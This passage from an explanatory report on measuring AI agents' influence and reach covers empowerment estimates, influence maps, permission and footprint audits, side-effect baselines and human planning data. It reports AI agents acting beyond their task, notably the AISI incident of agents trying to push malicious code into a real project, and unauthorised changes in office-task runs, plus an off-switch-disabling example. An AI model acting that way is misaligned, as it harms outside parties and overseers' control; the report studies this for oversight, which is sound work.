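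Song and colleagues checked the method in two text games, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could count states directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the counted values was 0.80 to 0.94, so the method mostly put states in the right order. The sizes of the estimates were less reliable, because agents in these games often averaged only 0.2 to 0.4 bits and typical errors were about 0.06 bits on the grid and 0.16 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. When another model reworded the observations, the method remained about as accurate as before, but the errors from direct counting rose to 0.30 and 0.44 bits.

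### Influence and success on web tasks

Song and colleagues then tested four models, all now old, on WebArena, a set of imitation websites with tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, where they suggest the difficult part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site gave a correlation of only 0.39, so an agent's effective empowerment on one site is a poor guide to its performance on another.

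The reward in this comparison gives less credit for a success the longer it takes. On the imitation of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, but GPT-4o was faster and earned more reward. It also had much higher effective empowerment, at 0.71 bits compared with 0.39. Measuring performance by success rate alone would have ranked o3 above GPT-4o.

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but still scored fairly high on empowerment. In about 40% of its runs, it left the imitation site for outside pages, mostly on the real Reddit, and the added variety of pages it saw raised its score. Opening a page there changes what the agent sees but almost nothing on Reddit itself. To measure what an agent can affect, an investigator should therefore record the state of the site rather than the agent's view of it.

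A customer-service benchmark had a similar problem. On airline tasks, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and more reward. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models called tools that didn't exist and got many different error messages, and the method counted this variety as influence.

The most useful result for monitoring comes from a version of the shopping administration site where agents had to find a username and password themselves. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details carried 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts averaged −0.09, even though true values can't be negative. The method picked out successful logins although nobody had specified that logging in was important. It could similarly flag when the delivery agent first uses its access to the shipping line.

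### Why bits are not yet reach

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of how far away they are. If the delivery agent can arrange forty containers in the yard in any order, it has 40! options, or about 159 bits. Being able to decide whether a ship calls at a foreign port adds only one more bit, so an auditor who saw only the total would learn almost nothing about the agent's influence there.

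*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any number of distinguishable behaviours and any distance, however small, one can construct a world in which all the behaviours lead to places within that distance of each other. Empowerment can therefore grow without limit while everything the agent affects stays within a tiny region. Salge and colleagues note that a little noise helps, because it makes neighbouring outcomes harder to distinguish, so widely separated ones count for more. But the amount of noise would then determine the result.

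Even on the grid, where more bits mean more reachable cells, the number of bits is a poor measure of distance. Doubling the steps from 10 to 20 on open ground doubles the distance the agent can travel but raises its empowerment only from 7.8 to 9.7 bits.

The analyst also decides in advance how far ahead to look, by choosing *n* in *n*-step empowerment or, in the version for language models, the discount factor γ, which sets how far ahead the later state tends to be. With γ = 0.9, only about one in 200 sampled states is 50 or more steps ahead, so the estimate would hardly change if the agent had complete control over everything after that. In one grid that Ji and colleagues studied, a room with two sides joined by a door, the squares with the most empowerment were in the middle of each side when γ was 0.5 and at the door when γ was 0.95.

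A very long horizon doesn't solve this. After enough steps, an agent in a 10-by-10 maze without closed-off areas can reach all 100 cells from any starting cell, so its empowerment is 6.6 bits everywhere, whether it needed 20 steps or 2,000.

### A map of influence by place and delay

To measure reach, an investigator can calculate influence separately for each place and each delay:

*M*(*x*, *t*) = max *I*(actions up to time *t*; state of place *x* at time *t*)

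If the state of a cell is whether the agent is in it, then on the open grid *M* is 1 bit for any cell within *t* steps, because the agent can choose to be there or not, and zero for any cell further away. Plotted with time on the vertical axis, the cells with 1 bit form a cone that widens by one cell per step, like the top half of Levin's diagram. In the corridor, the map also extends 10 cells after 10 steps. The two agents therefore have the same reach, even though the agent on the open grid has 7.8 bits of empowerment and the agent in the corridor has 4.4.

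The values on the map can't be added together. After 10 steps on open ground, the map has 221 cells with 1 bit each, but the agent can only be in one of them, so its total influence is only 7.8 bits.

Researchers already use local measures of this kind. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer et al., 2021) calculates how much information an action carries about the next state of one chosen object, and counts the agent as in control of that object if the value is above a threshold. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) explains how to estimate this by comparing a network's prediction of what the object will do after a particular action with its average prediction over many actions. *CAIMAN* (2025) uses the measure to train a robot to go where it can affect things, since the robot can only influence an object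 when it is close enough. These measures cover influence one step ahead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calculates empowerment over a chosen part of the future state at a chosen later time. Combining such measures into a map over many places and delays would be a new method.

For the delivery agent, the investigator could build the map in a simulation of the ports, ships and shops. Each run starts on Monday, and the investigator tosses a coin to decide whether to ask the agent to make something happen or to prevent it. The mutual information between the request and the outcome is a lower limit on *M*, because the request can affect the outcome only through what the agent does, and the agent may not be doing its best. Tossing a coin keeps the investigator from mistaking correlation for influence, which could happen with ordinary logs. If the agent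 cancels bookings whenever it reads a storm warning, its cancellations will predict port closures without causing them.

In this hypothetical table, the outcome matches the request equally often for both requests.

| Outcome | Place | Time | How often it matches the request | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container 17 is on a lorry | Warehouse | Tuesday | 99% | 0.92 |
| It is at the port | Home port | Friday | 90% | 0.53 |
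| It has cleared customs | Foreign port | In three weeks | 70% | 0.12 |
| Its bicycles are on sale | Shops abroad | November | 55% | 0.007 |

The agent's reach extends farther in space and time when the threshold is lower. At a threshold of 0.5 bits, it extends as far as the home port in space and Friday in time. At 0.1 bits, it extends to the foreign port and three weeks ahead, and at 0.005 bits, to the shops and November.

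It is better to choose a threshold for counting influence beforehand, according to how much influence would matter, such as being able to get the requested outcome 70% of the time. If the investigator instead counted any influence distinguishable from chance, the agent's measured reach would grow with the investigator's budget, because with more runs the investigator could detect weaker effects. For example, the November estimate of about 0.007 bits is what random variation would produce on average in 100 runs if the agent had no influence, and it would take around 800 runs to detect an effect that small reliably. The investigator should also publish the whole table so that readers can apply a different threshold.

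Other choices affect the map too. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) stresses that empowerment depends on a convention for resolution, meaning how finely one distinguishes between states. Recording the position of every bicycle in a shop would allow more bits than recording only whether any are on sale. The agent should also be able to respond to events during the run. Klyubin and colleagues have their agent choose all its actions at the start, but a delivery agent restricted in this way couldn't respond to a breakdown by replacing the lorry, so it would seem to have much less influence than it has.

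For an agent that works through software, effort may be a better measure of distance than kilometres. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) defines the distance between two states as the least effort needed to get from one to the other. This distance can depend on direction, since climbing a hill takes more effort than descending it. By this measure, a foreign port that the agent can reach with one command is closer than a local yard that it can reach only by telephone. A map drawn this way would show how hard it is for the agent to affect each place, but comparing the result with the distance in an agent's goal scope would still require kilometres.

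### What influence reveals about goals

The map measures capability reach, and an agent may never use most of that reach. For example, the delivery agent could have influence over sales in November but no goals concerning them. The map can still replace the control runs in perturbation tests, because it shows where the agent could respond to a disturbance if it tried.

Effective empowerment can be poor evidence of how far an agent's goals reach, even though it uses the agent's actual choices. It measures how much those choices vary, and an agent firmly pursuing one goal may hardly vary them. The mouse that always goes right for the cheese has an effective empowerment of zero. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that the same is true of any agent whose goal and situation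 fully determine its actions, because once the goal is known, the actions carry no further information. Song and colleagues got enough variety by giving their agents many different tasks. If their method were applied to an agent doing one long job, the agent's score could fall as it became more single-minded.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that empowerment limits how much an observer can learn about an agent's goal from what happens. Identifying which of 16 equally likely goals an agent has takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the agent can produce only two distinguishable outcomes, the observer learns at most 1 bit and still has about eight candidates. The limit can be tighter if different goals lead to the same behaviour, as the delivery agent's possible goals do in an ordinary week.

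An agent can have a large influence that it can't steer. Weather is chaotic, so the air disturbed by a lorry the agent is driving could determine whether it rains in another country a month later. That rain would be part of the agent's footprint, but the agent couldn't have caused it on purpose.

In information theory, an agent's influence can depend on what it knows. Suppose an agent chooses when a lorry leaves, and it rains if the lorry leaves early and a coin shows heads, or if the lorry leaves late and the coin shows tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the departure time determines whether it rains. If the agent can see the coin, it can bring about rain or prevent it, so it has 1 bit of influence. If it can't, the chance of rain is 50% whatever it does, so it has no influence. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing less about its situation never increases an agent's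 empowerment.

Investigators can easily overestimate an agent's reach in a simulation. If they restart every run from the same Monday, with the same hidden weather, leaving early or late may appear to control the rain. The hidden conditions should therefore vary from run to run, as they would in the real world.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could achieve its goal from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have. On the grid, this measure ranks positions in the same order as empowerment. Suppose the goal is to be in a particular cell after 10 steps, and each of 1,000 cells is equally likely to be the target. On open ground, the agent could achieve 221 of these goals, for an average success rate of 22.1%. In the corridor, it could achieve 21, or 2.1%.

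The two measures can disagree when outcomes are uncertain, as one of Ji and colleagues' examples shows. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, an agent at position A can reach either of two places with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. At position B, it can aim for those two places or a third, but it reaches its target 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. Its empowerment there is 0.66 bits. But if each of the three places is equally likely to be its goal, it succeeds 67% of the time from A and 80% from B.

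The gap is larger when most of the agent's influence is over things that no goal requires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two versions of a robot assistant for a person who has four possible goals and three steps. One version blocks all four goals but lets the person play with a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other version freezes the switches but lets the person reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The first version therefore scores much higher on empowerment, even though it blocks every goal.

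Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the agent gets what it was trying for. If an interface swaps two outcomes, someone who requests one always gets the other. The requests carry as much information as before, but a person who doesn't notice the swap never succeeds. The ability to achieve goals depends on knowing which request produces which outcome, while channel capacity is calculated as if the agent made the best possible use of its actions.

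Empowerment matches goal achievability more closely in less contrived cases. In 1,000 random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked 50 states by empowerment and by a score that rises as goals become more achievable. The average rank correlation was 0.58, even though every outcome was a possible goal and none were swapped. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment guarantees some average success when an agent faces rewards spread evenly over a set of separate states, but that this guarantee can disappear when rewards are concentrated on a few outcomes, as they are in most real tasks.

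Average success is easier to interpret than empowerment as a measure of reach. An investigator can limit the possible goals to one place and one delay and report how often the agent achieves them, as in the percentage column of the table above. But someone has to choose the goals, and if the list omits foreign ports, the investigator won't learn that the agent can affect them. Empowerment is useful for finding influence that nobody thought to list.

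Turner and colleagues' main result also makes power weak evidence of a distant goal. As Ji and colleagues summarise it, under certain symmetry conditions, optimal agents prefer actions that leave them many future options. Agents with very different goals could therefore seek the same kinds of influence. The delivery agent might want more access to the shipping line whether it cares about Friday or November. If the agent gave up influence it needed this week for influence useful only in November, that would be stronger evidence of a distant goal.

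## Measuring how far actions reach through tools and networks

An influence map takes hundreds of runs in a simulation, and few firms can simulate every port, shop and inbox their agents deal with. But they do have their agents' permissions and logs. An investigator can use the permissions for an access audit, which lists what an agent could affect, and the logs for a footprint audit, which traces what it did affect.

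### Listing what an agent could affect

The auditor starts with the agent's tools, accounts, permissions and spending limits, and the people it can message. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) has a checklist that includes items an auditor could easily forget, such as open browser sessions, stored passwords, the agent's own memory and physical devices. The auditor then follows each item outward. If the agent can edit a program, the people who run the program are one link further out, and their customers are two.

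Security engineers call the total the blast radius. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) defines it as a weighted sum:

reach = Σ *w*(*v*), over every *v* reachable from the starting point

Here *v* is a service and *w*(*v*) is a weight for its importance. If every weight is 1, the sum is the number of services the agent can reach. A service the agent can reach by two routes counts once.

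An agent can also reach further by combining tools than by using each separately. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and send email. It can leak the documents, although neither permission allows this by itself. An agent with access to an email account can also receive password-reset links, so the auditor should list every service registered to that address.

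Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an agent's blast radius depends on what the agent is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt does not reduce it. An approval step therefore counts as a limit on the agent's reach only if software outside the model enforces it.

### An agent with email, a code repository and a payment card

Suppose the bicycle exporter has a second agent, which maintains a small program for calculating the postage on bicycle parts. Forty online shops use the program and install new versions automatically. The agent can email 30 organisations in the firm's address book, publish new versions from the firm's code repository, and use a payment card at five approved sellers. (All the figures in this example are assumptions.)

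The auditor assumes that each organisation emailed may involve two others, and that each seller has one supplier, which has one of its own. A new version of the program first changes the exporter's own repository, then the 40 shops, then the eight couriers that carry the shops' parcels. The table counts each outside organisation once.

| Route | One link away | Two links away | Three links away |
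|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Repository | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Payment card | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total | 35 | 140 | 273 |

The firm now requires a person to approve every payment, and every email except those to six regular suppliers. Without approval, the agent can reach only 6, 12 and 24 organisations by email at the three distances, and none with its card. The firm can also withdraw a faulty version of the program, which returns the shops to the previous one, so the auditor can set aside the 48 organisations on that route because the effects on them are reversible.

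| What the auditor counts | Within one link | Within two links | Within three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35 | 140 | 273 |
| What the agent can reach without approval | 6 | 58 | 90 |
| The same, leaving out what the firm can reverse within a day | 6 | 18 | 42 |

Both reductions depend on people. If the approver clicks "yes" without reading, the total goes back up. Withdrawing a version doesn't undo what happened while it was in use. If each shop takes 500 orders a month, a faulty version that runs in all of them for a day gets the postage wrong on about 670 orders. It is safer to treat a reversible change as short-lived than as no change.

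The email figures are the weakest because somebody has to decide to forward an email, whereas a shop installs an update automatically. The auditor should therefore mark which links need a human decision. The first figure also depends on the address book. If the agent could write to any address, it would be one link away from most people on the internet.

In Muruaga's design, an agent that delegates work passes on only those of its permissions that the new agent's role also allows, so each agent's reach is no larger than that of the one before it. But this works only where one system enforces the rule. A practitioner quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worries that when a company's agent deals with another company's agent, the second agent may have access to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. The first company's auditor probably can't see those links.

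### Why kilometres mean little on a network

An agent can email someone in Singapore as easily as someone in the next office, so distance in kilometres barely affects what it can do there.

It is also often unclear where to measure from. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from internet addresses that about half the downloads of tools for agents came from the United States. These addresses locate the computer that downloaded the tool, which may be far from anything the tool changes. For example, one popular tool for making financial trades gets most of its downloads from Cyprus, but the people on the other side of those trades could be anywhere.

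The table compares four alternatives to kilometres, assuming that the organisations in the postage example are in 14 countries and that each order comes from a different customer.

| Unit | The postage agent, within three links | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 273 | A one-person shop counts as much as a bank |
| Jurisdictions | 14 | One email to a country counts as much as a thousand |
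| People affected | Up to 20,000 shop customers a month | A small overcharge counts as much as an emptied account |
| Steps of causation | 3 | The number depends on how finely the auditor divides the chain |

The counts of organisations and people are the most informative pair, because either can be large while the other is small. Most of the 273 organisations come from email, but nearly all the customers come from the repository. The number of jurisdictions matters to a regulator and is the closest of the four measures to ordinary distance. The number of steps is more useful for deciding where the audit stops than as a result. To compare reach with goal scope, the investigator has to express the goal in the same units. For instance, a goal of correcting the postage to Norway concerns the exporter and the 40 shops.

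### What deployed agents can access

Stein collected 177,436 public tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of public MCP servers (small programs that each offer one or more tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

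A download shows that someone installed a tool, but an agent may never have used it. Stein warns that download figures may mostly show what developers are trying out, and they leave out companies' private tools. So the figures are better evidence of the trend than of how much agents do.

General-purpose tools, such as web browsers, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. This makes access audits harder, because a browser can reach any site where the agent has, or can create, an account, while the reach of a tool that transfers one cryptocurrency is fairly clear.

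*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously had no documented way. The index is based on public information rather than tests of the agents, so some may have controls that their makers haven't described.

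Anthropic studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its public interface. Of these, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) seemed irreversible. Claude judged each call separately, so it could rate an edit to a file as reversible even if forty shops were about to install the file.

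### Tracing what an agent did affect

For a footprint audit, the auditor extracts from the logs every action that changed something and records what changed, whose it was, where it was, when it changed and when, if ever, someone undid the change. The auditor then follows each change outward, as in the access audit, but includes a link only if there is evidence that the effect passed along it.

Suppose the postage agent publishes its correction for Norway at 10:00 on Monday, and the new version adds tax twice. Twelve shops install it immediately. A developer notices the error at 16:00 and withdraws the new version.

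| Change | Who it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version in the repository | The exporter | 6 hours |
| Wrong postage on display | 12 shops in four countries | 6 hours |
| Overcharges | About 50 customers | Up to nine days, until the last refund |
| Email asking for a new price list | One supplier | One day, until it replies |

The footprint is 13 outside organisations and about 50 customers, out of the 273 organisations and 20,000 customers that the agent could have affected. The longest change lasts nine days, although the agent may have worked for only ten minutes. Some effects, such as an overcharged customer never returning to the shop, leave no record linking them to a line of code.

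*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) automates the first part of such an audit. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed the changes that each request authorised. A program then extracted every successful change from the logs and removed the authorised ones. At least one unauthorised change remained in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. In 7.6% of runs, an unauthorised change was visible outside the organisation, for example because the agent had emailed an outsider.

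Many of these runs would have passed an ordinary test, since 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous, such as to forward Alice's email when two of her emails had the same subject. It was 8.4% in the other tasks. In the ambiguous tasks, any change the agent made before asking for clarification counted as unauthorised. Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common for items that were part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as for items that stood alone or involved outside recipients. The method measures whether a change was authorised, but not how much harm it did or how long it lasted.

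Effects can spread faster than anyone can trace them. *Airlock* (2026) followed faults through seven workflows in which agents used each other's results. By the time a late alert came, a fault had typically reached five tasks, or 48% of those it would eventually reach. In one workflow, the late alert came 15 seconds after an assistant began working from a faulty schedule.

Tracing an agent's actions often means searching other organisations' logs, where the agent may be hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents. Only seven have stable, published technical details that let a website identify them, and six present themselves as ordinary browsers.

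Even an agent's own logs can be too long for people to read. When Anthropic searched for cases where Claude had acted on the open internet during cybersecurity tests, an initial scan for signs such as public internet addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

### A footprint larger than the task

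In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acted well beyond their assigned task, which was to solve a security challenge inside a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

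In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The agents' actions also involved other people outside the test, and some later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left in public. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and later worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what was left. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

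Although the assigned task involved no outside organisations, the agents' footprint included at least GitHub, the project and the people they contacted. An access audit would have shown this was possible, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI cautions that a few events under such unusual conditions don't show how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

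### What would have happened anyway

A footprint should include only what the agent changed, so the auditor has to decide what would have happened without the agent. Researchers face the same question when they train agents to avoid side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. They reduce the agent's reward by an amount that depends on how much the world differs from a baseline.

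*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines for measuring an agent's side effects in small simulated worlds. One was the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would be irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, even though their task gave them no reason to stop the customer from eating it.

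The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. It fixes the sushi problem but can lead an agent to undo its own work. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt, then put it back on the belt so that it would break, because it would have broken without the agent. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

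The choice matters just as much in an audit. Suppose a courier changes its prices on Wednesday, which stops the old version of the postage program from working. In one case, the agent publishes an update on Tuesday that keeps the program running. In another, it publishes the same update but withdraws it on Thursday. The table shows how many shops the auditor would count as changed on Friday.

| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
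|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the update | 0 | 40 | 40 for Tuesday's action |
| Publishes it, then withdraws it | 40 | 0 | 40 for Tuesday's action and 40 for Thursday's |

In the first case, the starting-state baseline captures none of what the agent achieved, because the shops work on Friday just as they did on Monday. In the second, the inaction baseline gives a footprint of zero, although the agent repaired 40 shops and then broke them again. The stepwise baseline is best for an audit because it links each effect to an action.

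The auditor also has to follow both possibilities far enough ahead. On Tuesday evening the program works with or without the update, so an audit that stopped there would find no effect. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a similar problem with an agent that can disable its off switch. If the agent would otherwise have one more step before shutting down, comparing only the next step gives a very small penalty for disabling the switch.

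"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty compared with that baseline. For the exporter's delivery agent, inaction could mean that forty containers stay in the warehouse, or that a clerk books the lorries instead. If the clerk would have made the same bookings, the agent's footprint is forty containers under the first baseline and almost nothing under the second. The auditor should state which baseline applies.

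Once there is a baseline, the researchers need a way to measure the difference from it. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

difference = (1/*N*) × Σ max( *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0 )

*N* is the number of possible states, and *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose there are ten states, *R* is 1 for any reachable state, and the agent could have reached all ten if it had done nothing. If it pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only six, the difference is 4/10, or 0.4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, would give any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase would count as much as breaking a hundred.

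Turner and colleagues' alternative, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of other goals that the agent might have had:

penalty = Σ | *Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing) |

*Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* from then on. The formula uses absolute differences, so gaining abilities counts as well as losing them. If the delivery agent gave itself access to another shipping line and never used it, the penalty would still include this change. The measure therefore partly tracks changes in capability reach, while a footprint audit covers what the agent did with those abilities.

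In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make agents avoid most of the side effects tested. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur. But Krakovna and colleagues could simulate exactly what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can do for forty real shops. The exporter could estimate this by sending each update to a random half of the shops first and comparing the two halves.

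### Accidents and aims

The double tax reached customers in four countries because shops install updates automatically. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to overcharge anyone, but neither audit can rule it out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes the same limit in its analysis of permissions, which can identify an arrangement that needs review but can't establish malicious intent. To check the agent's intent, the firm would need a perturbation test, such as telling the agent about the overcharges and seeing whether it corrects the program.

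An agent's plan can reach further than its goal. In AISI's case, the agents deliberately acted on people outside the test, but AISI concludes that they did so to complete the task they had been set. The outside project was a means to a goal inside the simulated network, much as attacking Hugging Face was a means to passing marks for the agents in that case. AISI's case is therefore not clear evidence of a distant goal.

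An investigator can test whether a distant outcome is only a means by offering the agent an easier route nearby. An agent that wanted only to solve the challenge should then leave the outside project alone. AISI's runs come close to this test but are inconclusive. Some agents wrongly believed that the task had no solution within its limits, which could explain why they went beyond them. Others went beyond them despite having the instructions they needed, but they may have missed the easier route or distrusted it. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. A cleaner test would let an agent finish the challenge while its proposed change to the project was still awaiting approval, then check whether it kept trying to get the change accepted.

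## How far human and institutional goals reach

Suppose tests show that the exporter's delivery agent works towards outcomes three weeks away, keeps an instruction for five days and plans three steps ahead. To judge whether those figures are high, the firm needs to know how the clerk who used to book its lorries would have scored. But researchers have seldom measured people in the same way as AI agents, and some of the measures have no human figure.

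| Measure for AI agents | Nearest human evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal scope | Samples of everyday thoughts, and choices about delayed money | Perturbation tests on people |
| Time horizon | The experts METR timed | A separate human score, since their times define the scale |
| Persistence | Diaries of everyday intentions, and histories of long projects | Controlled data beyond a few days |
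| Planning depth | Board games and puzzles | Tests that change one step of a person's plan |
| Influence in bits | None | A map of one person's influence by place and delay |
| Access and footprint | None | An audit of one person with and without tools |

### Steps ahead in a game

Planning depth has the best human data. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had people play a version of noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board, where the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers then built a model of a human player. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three in a row, and explores the most promising continuations. Sometimes it overlooks a pattern, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model to predict each person's moves as well as possible. They defined that person's planning depth as the length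 of the best line of play the model found, counting both players' moves.

Most people planned between four and six moves ahead. Thirty people who played over five sessions came to plan about one move further, and 1,000 users of a phone app gained nearly as much over 100 games. The thirty also gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46.

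The evidence that planning depth increases with practice is stronger than the evidence for any particular depth. Players usually report looking fewer moves ahead than the model estimates, and the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell, and nobody can tell from the moves alone which stopping rule is right. The later moves in a line of play are also vaguer than the first few.

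Beginners may hardly look ahead at all. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave over 1,000 people a selection from 121 board games, nearly all of them unfamiliar. A model that looks one move ahead described these novices best. For example, when 238 people judged the fairness of games they hadn't yet played, the one-move model explained 81% of the variation between games, compared with 65% for a model that looks about five moves ahead. The one-move model judges a game by simulating it about six times, often to the end. Someone can therefore imagine a whole game while looking only one move ahead at each turn.

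A person doesn't have one fixed planning depth either. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, set puzzles in which people had to collect every gem on a grid without crossing their own path. Some puzzles yielded to always taking the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared people's first attempts with eight computer planners, each with a different depth. At every level of difficulty, the best match was the planner with just enough depth to solve the puzzle. An easy puzzle therefore shows what the puzzle demanded and says little about the person's limit. (The analysis covered the 65 most persistent of 160 recruits, who may have been better planners than the rest.)

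Eluchans and colleagues cite older estimates that top chess players plan 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most. They also cite a study that puts the average for grandmasters at 13.8. Because these estimates vary so widely, a claim that some AI plans "further than a grandmaster" needs to say how planning depth was measured.

A person who spends a minute on a move can work through the steps one at a time, much as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning, so none of these figures corresponds to a single forward pass. It is fairer to compare them with the twenty steps that models managed on star-shaped graphs when they could write than with the seven that GPT-5.4 managed without writing. To get properly matched numbers, an investigator could have an AI play four-in-a-row and fit the same model to its moves.

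### How far ahead people think

Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili (2022), in *Prospective memories in the wild*, messaged 250 people, half of them 23 or younger, at random moments six times a day for five days and asked what they were thinking about. On average, 32% of their thoughts concerned the future. Of those, 59% concerned the next 24 hours and only 5% concerned anything a year or more away, so roughly one thought in sixty reached that far. *Conversational Time Travel* cites a diary study in which people noticed about 59 thoughts about the future on a typical day. If 5% of those also concerned anything a year or more away, that would be about three a day.

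People report thinking much further ahead when asked to describe their usual thoughts. In *Does episodic future thinking differ when considering the future*, Milfont, Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis surveyed 212 American adults in 2024. Participants asked about the future in general most often chose "between 1 and 5 years". The gap probably comes from the method. People think about dinner many times a day but are unlikely to mention it when they sum up how they think about the future, so the random messages are the better guide to what occupies them.

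People's answers also depended on the topic. Seven of the 69 people asked about the natural environment chose more than 30 years, compared with only one of the 73 in the general group.

People also have difficulty picturing the distant future. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports a web survey of 572 volunteers in 24 countries. The word "future" made them think of a point 15 years away on average (median 10), and their imagination went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. The Institute for the Future's *The American Future Gap* surveyed more than 2,800 American adults online. According to Milfont and colleagues, 27% of them rarely thought more than five years ahead, and 53% rarely thought 30 years ahead.

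All of this concerns what people think about, but goal scope depends on where they put their effort. To measure the clerk's goal scope, an investigator would have to disturb something distant, for example by telling her that her pension fund is in trouble, and see whether she acts. Ethics committees would object to most such tests, but similar disturbances sometimes happen on their own.

### How steeply people discount

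Choices about delayed money come closer to revealing effort. Kris Kirby and colleagues (1999) gave a 27-question test to 56 heroin users and 60 people who did not use drugs. The heroin users' discount rate *k* averaged 0.025 per day, at which a reward loses half its value in 40 days. The others averaged 0.013, the same as in the human group compared earlier with language models.

Taken literally, a *k* of 0.013 makes $1,000 in a year worth about $174 today. Few people who save for a house discount the future that steeply. The sums in the questionnaire were under $100 and the longest delay was about six months, so applying the curve to decades is risky.

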